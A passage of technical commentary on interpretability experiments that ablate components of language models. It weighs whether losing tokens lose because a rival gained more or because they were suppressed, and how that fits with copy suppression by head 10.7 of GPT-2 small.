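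Oskin also removed the eight components that most promoted the winner, which changed the prediction in 30 to 72% of pairs. Removing the eight that most lowered the loser made the loser win in 8 to 26% of pairs, but removing components that lowered some other token would have made that token win as often. This control suggests that the losing token was not specifically suppressed.

The two ranges aren't directly comparable. When he removes the winner's promoters, any change of prediction seems to count as a success, but when he removes the loser's suppressors, one particular token has to take first place. Even so, the removals and the comparison against other tokens are reasonable evidence that tokens in these pairs usually lose because a rival gained more.

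The pairs are weaker evidence about right answers in particular, because Oskin chose positions by the model's confidence and not by whether the prediction was correct. The losing token is a plausible candidate from another context and will often be the wrong continuation. In principle, most losing tokens could be overtaken while the model still suppresses right answers in special cases such as letter counting.

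### How copy suppression fits in

In copy suppression, a component such as head 10.7 of GPT-2 small clearly lowers the logit of a particular token. The evidence for this is stronger than for suppression in letter counting or confident factual errors. If Oskin found no special opposition to losing tokens, that result needs to be reconciled with copy suppression.

They may not conflict, because one describes what a particular head does and the other describes why tokens usually lose. The following explanations are inferences from how the studies worked, not experimental results.

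Copy suppression requires the losing token to appear earlier in the text. Oskin's pairs share only their last four tokens, so the losing token at one position may never have appeared in the text before it. The letter-counting prompts don't contain the right digit, and factual questions rarely contain their own answers. A head like 10.7 would have little to attend to in these cases, so copy suppression in GPT-2 small gives no reason to expect late layers to push down the right count.

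Half of head 10.7's benefit comes from 5% of predictions, so the head might decide the outcome in only a few of 100 pairs.

If opposing contributions are 20 times the net total, as in Oskin's main model, a token with a net total of 10 logits has 200 logits of contributions against it. A head that lowered the token's logit by another 2 would increase that opposition by 1%. The increase would almost certainly not show up in a comparison with other tokens, even though 2 logits is enough to decide many close predictions.

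Oskin treats each of the 64 dimensions of a head's output as a separate component, so removing eight components leaves at least 56 of any head's dimensions in place. If a head spreads its suppression over many dimensions, this test would remove only a small part of that suppression.

A test that counts a head as a suppressor only if removing it changes the top token can miss real suppression. Suppose a head lowers the losing token's logit by 1.5 and the winner leads by 4. Removing the head reduces the lead to 2.5, so the top token stays the same and the test records no effect. Leads are typically three to five logits, so only removing a very strong suppressor could change the top token. Studies of copy suppression mostly measured logits and margins, which would have detected the change of 1.5.

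A researcher could easily test these explanations by choosing pairs in which the losing token appears earlier in the text, removing whole heads, and recording the changes in the loser's logit and margin. If copy suppression matters in these cases, removing a head like 10.7 should raise the loser's logit more than those of other plausible tokens, even when the winner stays first.
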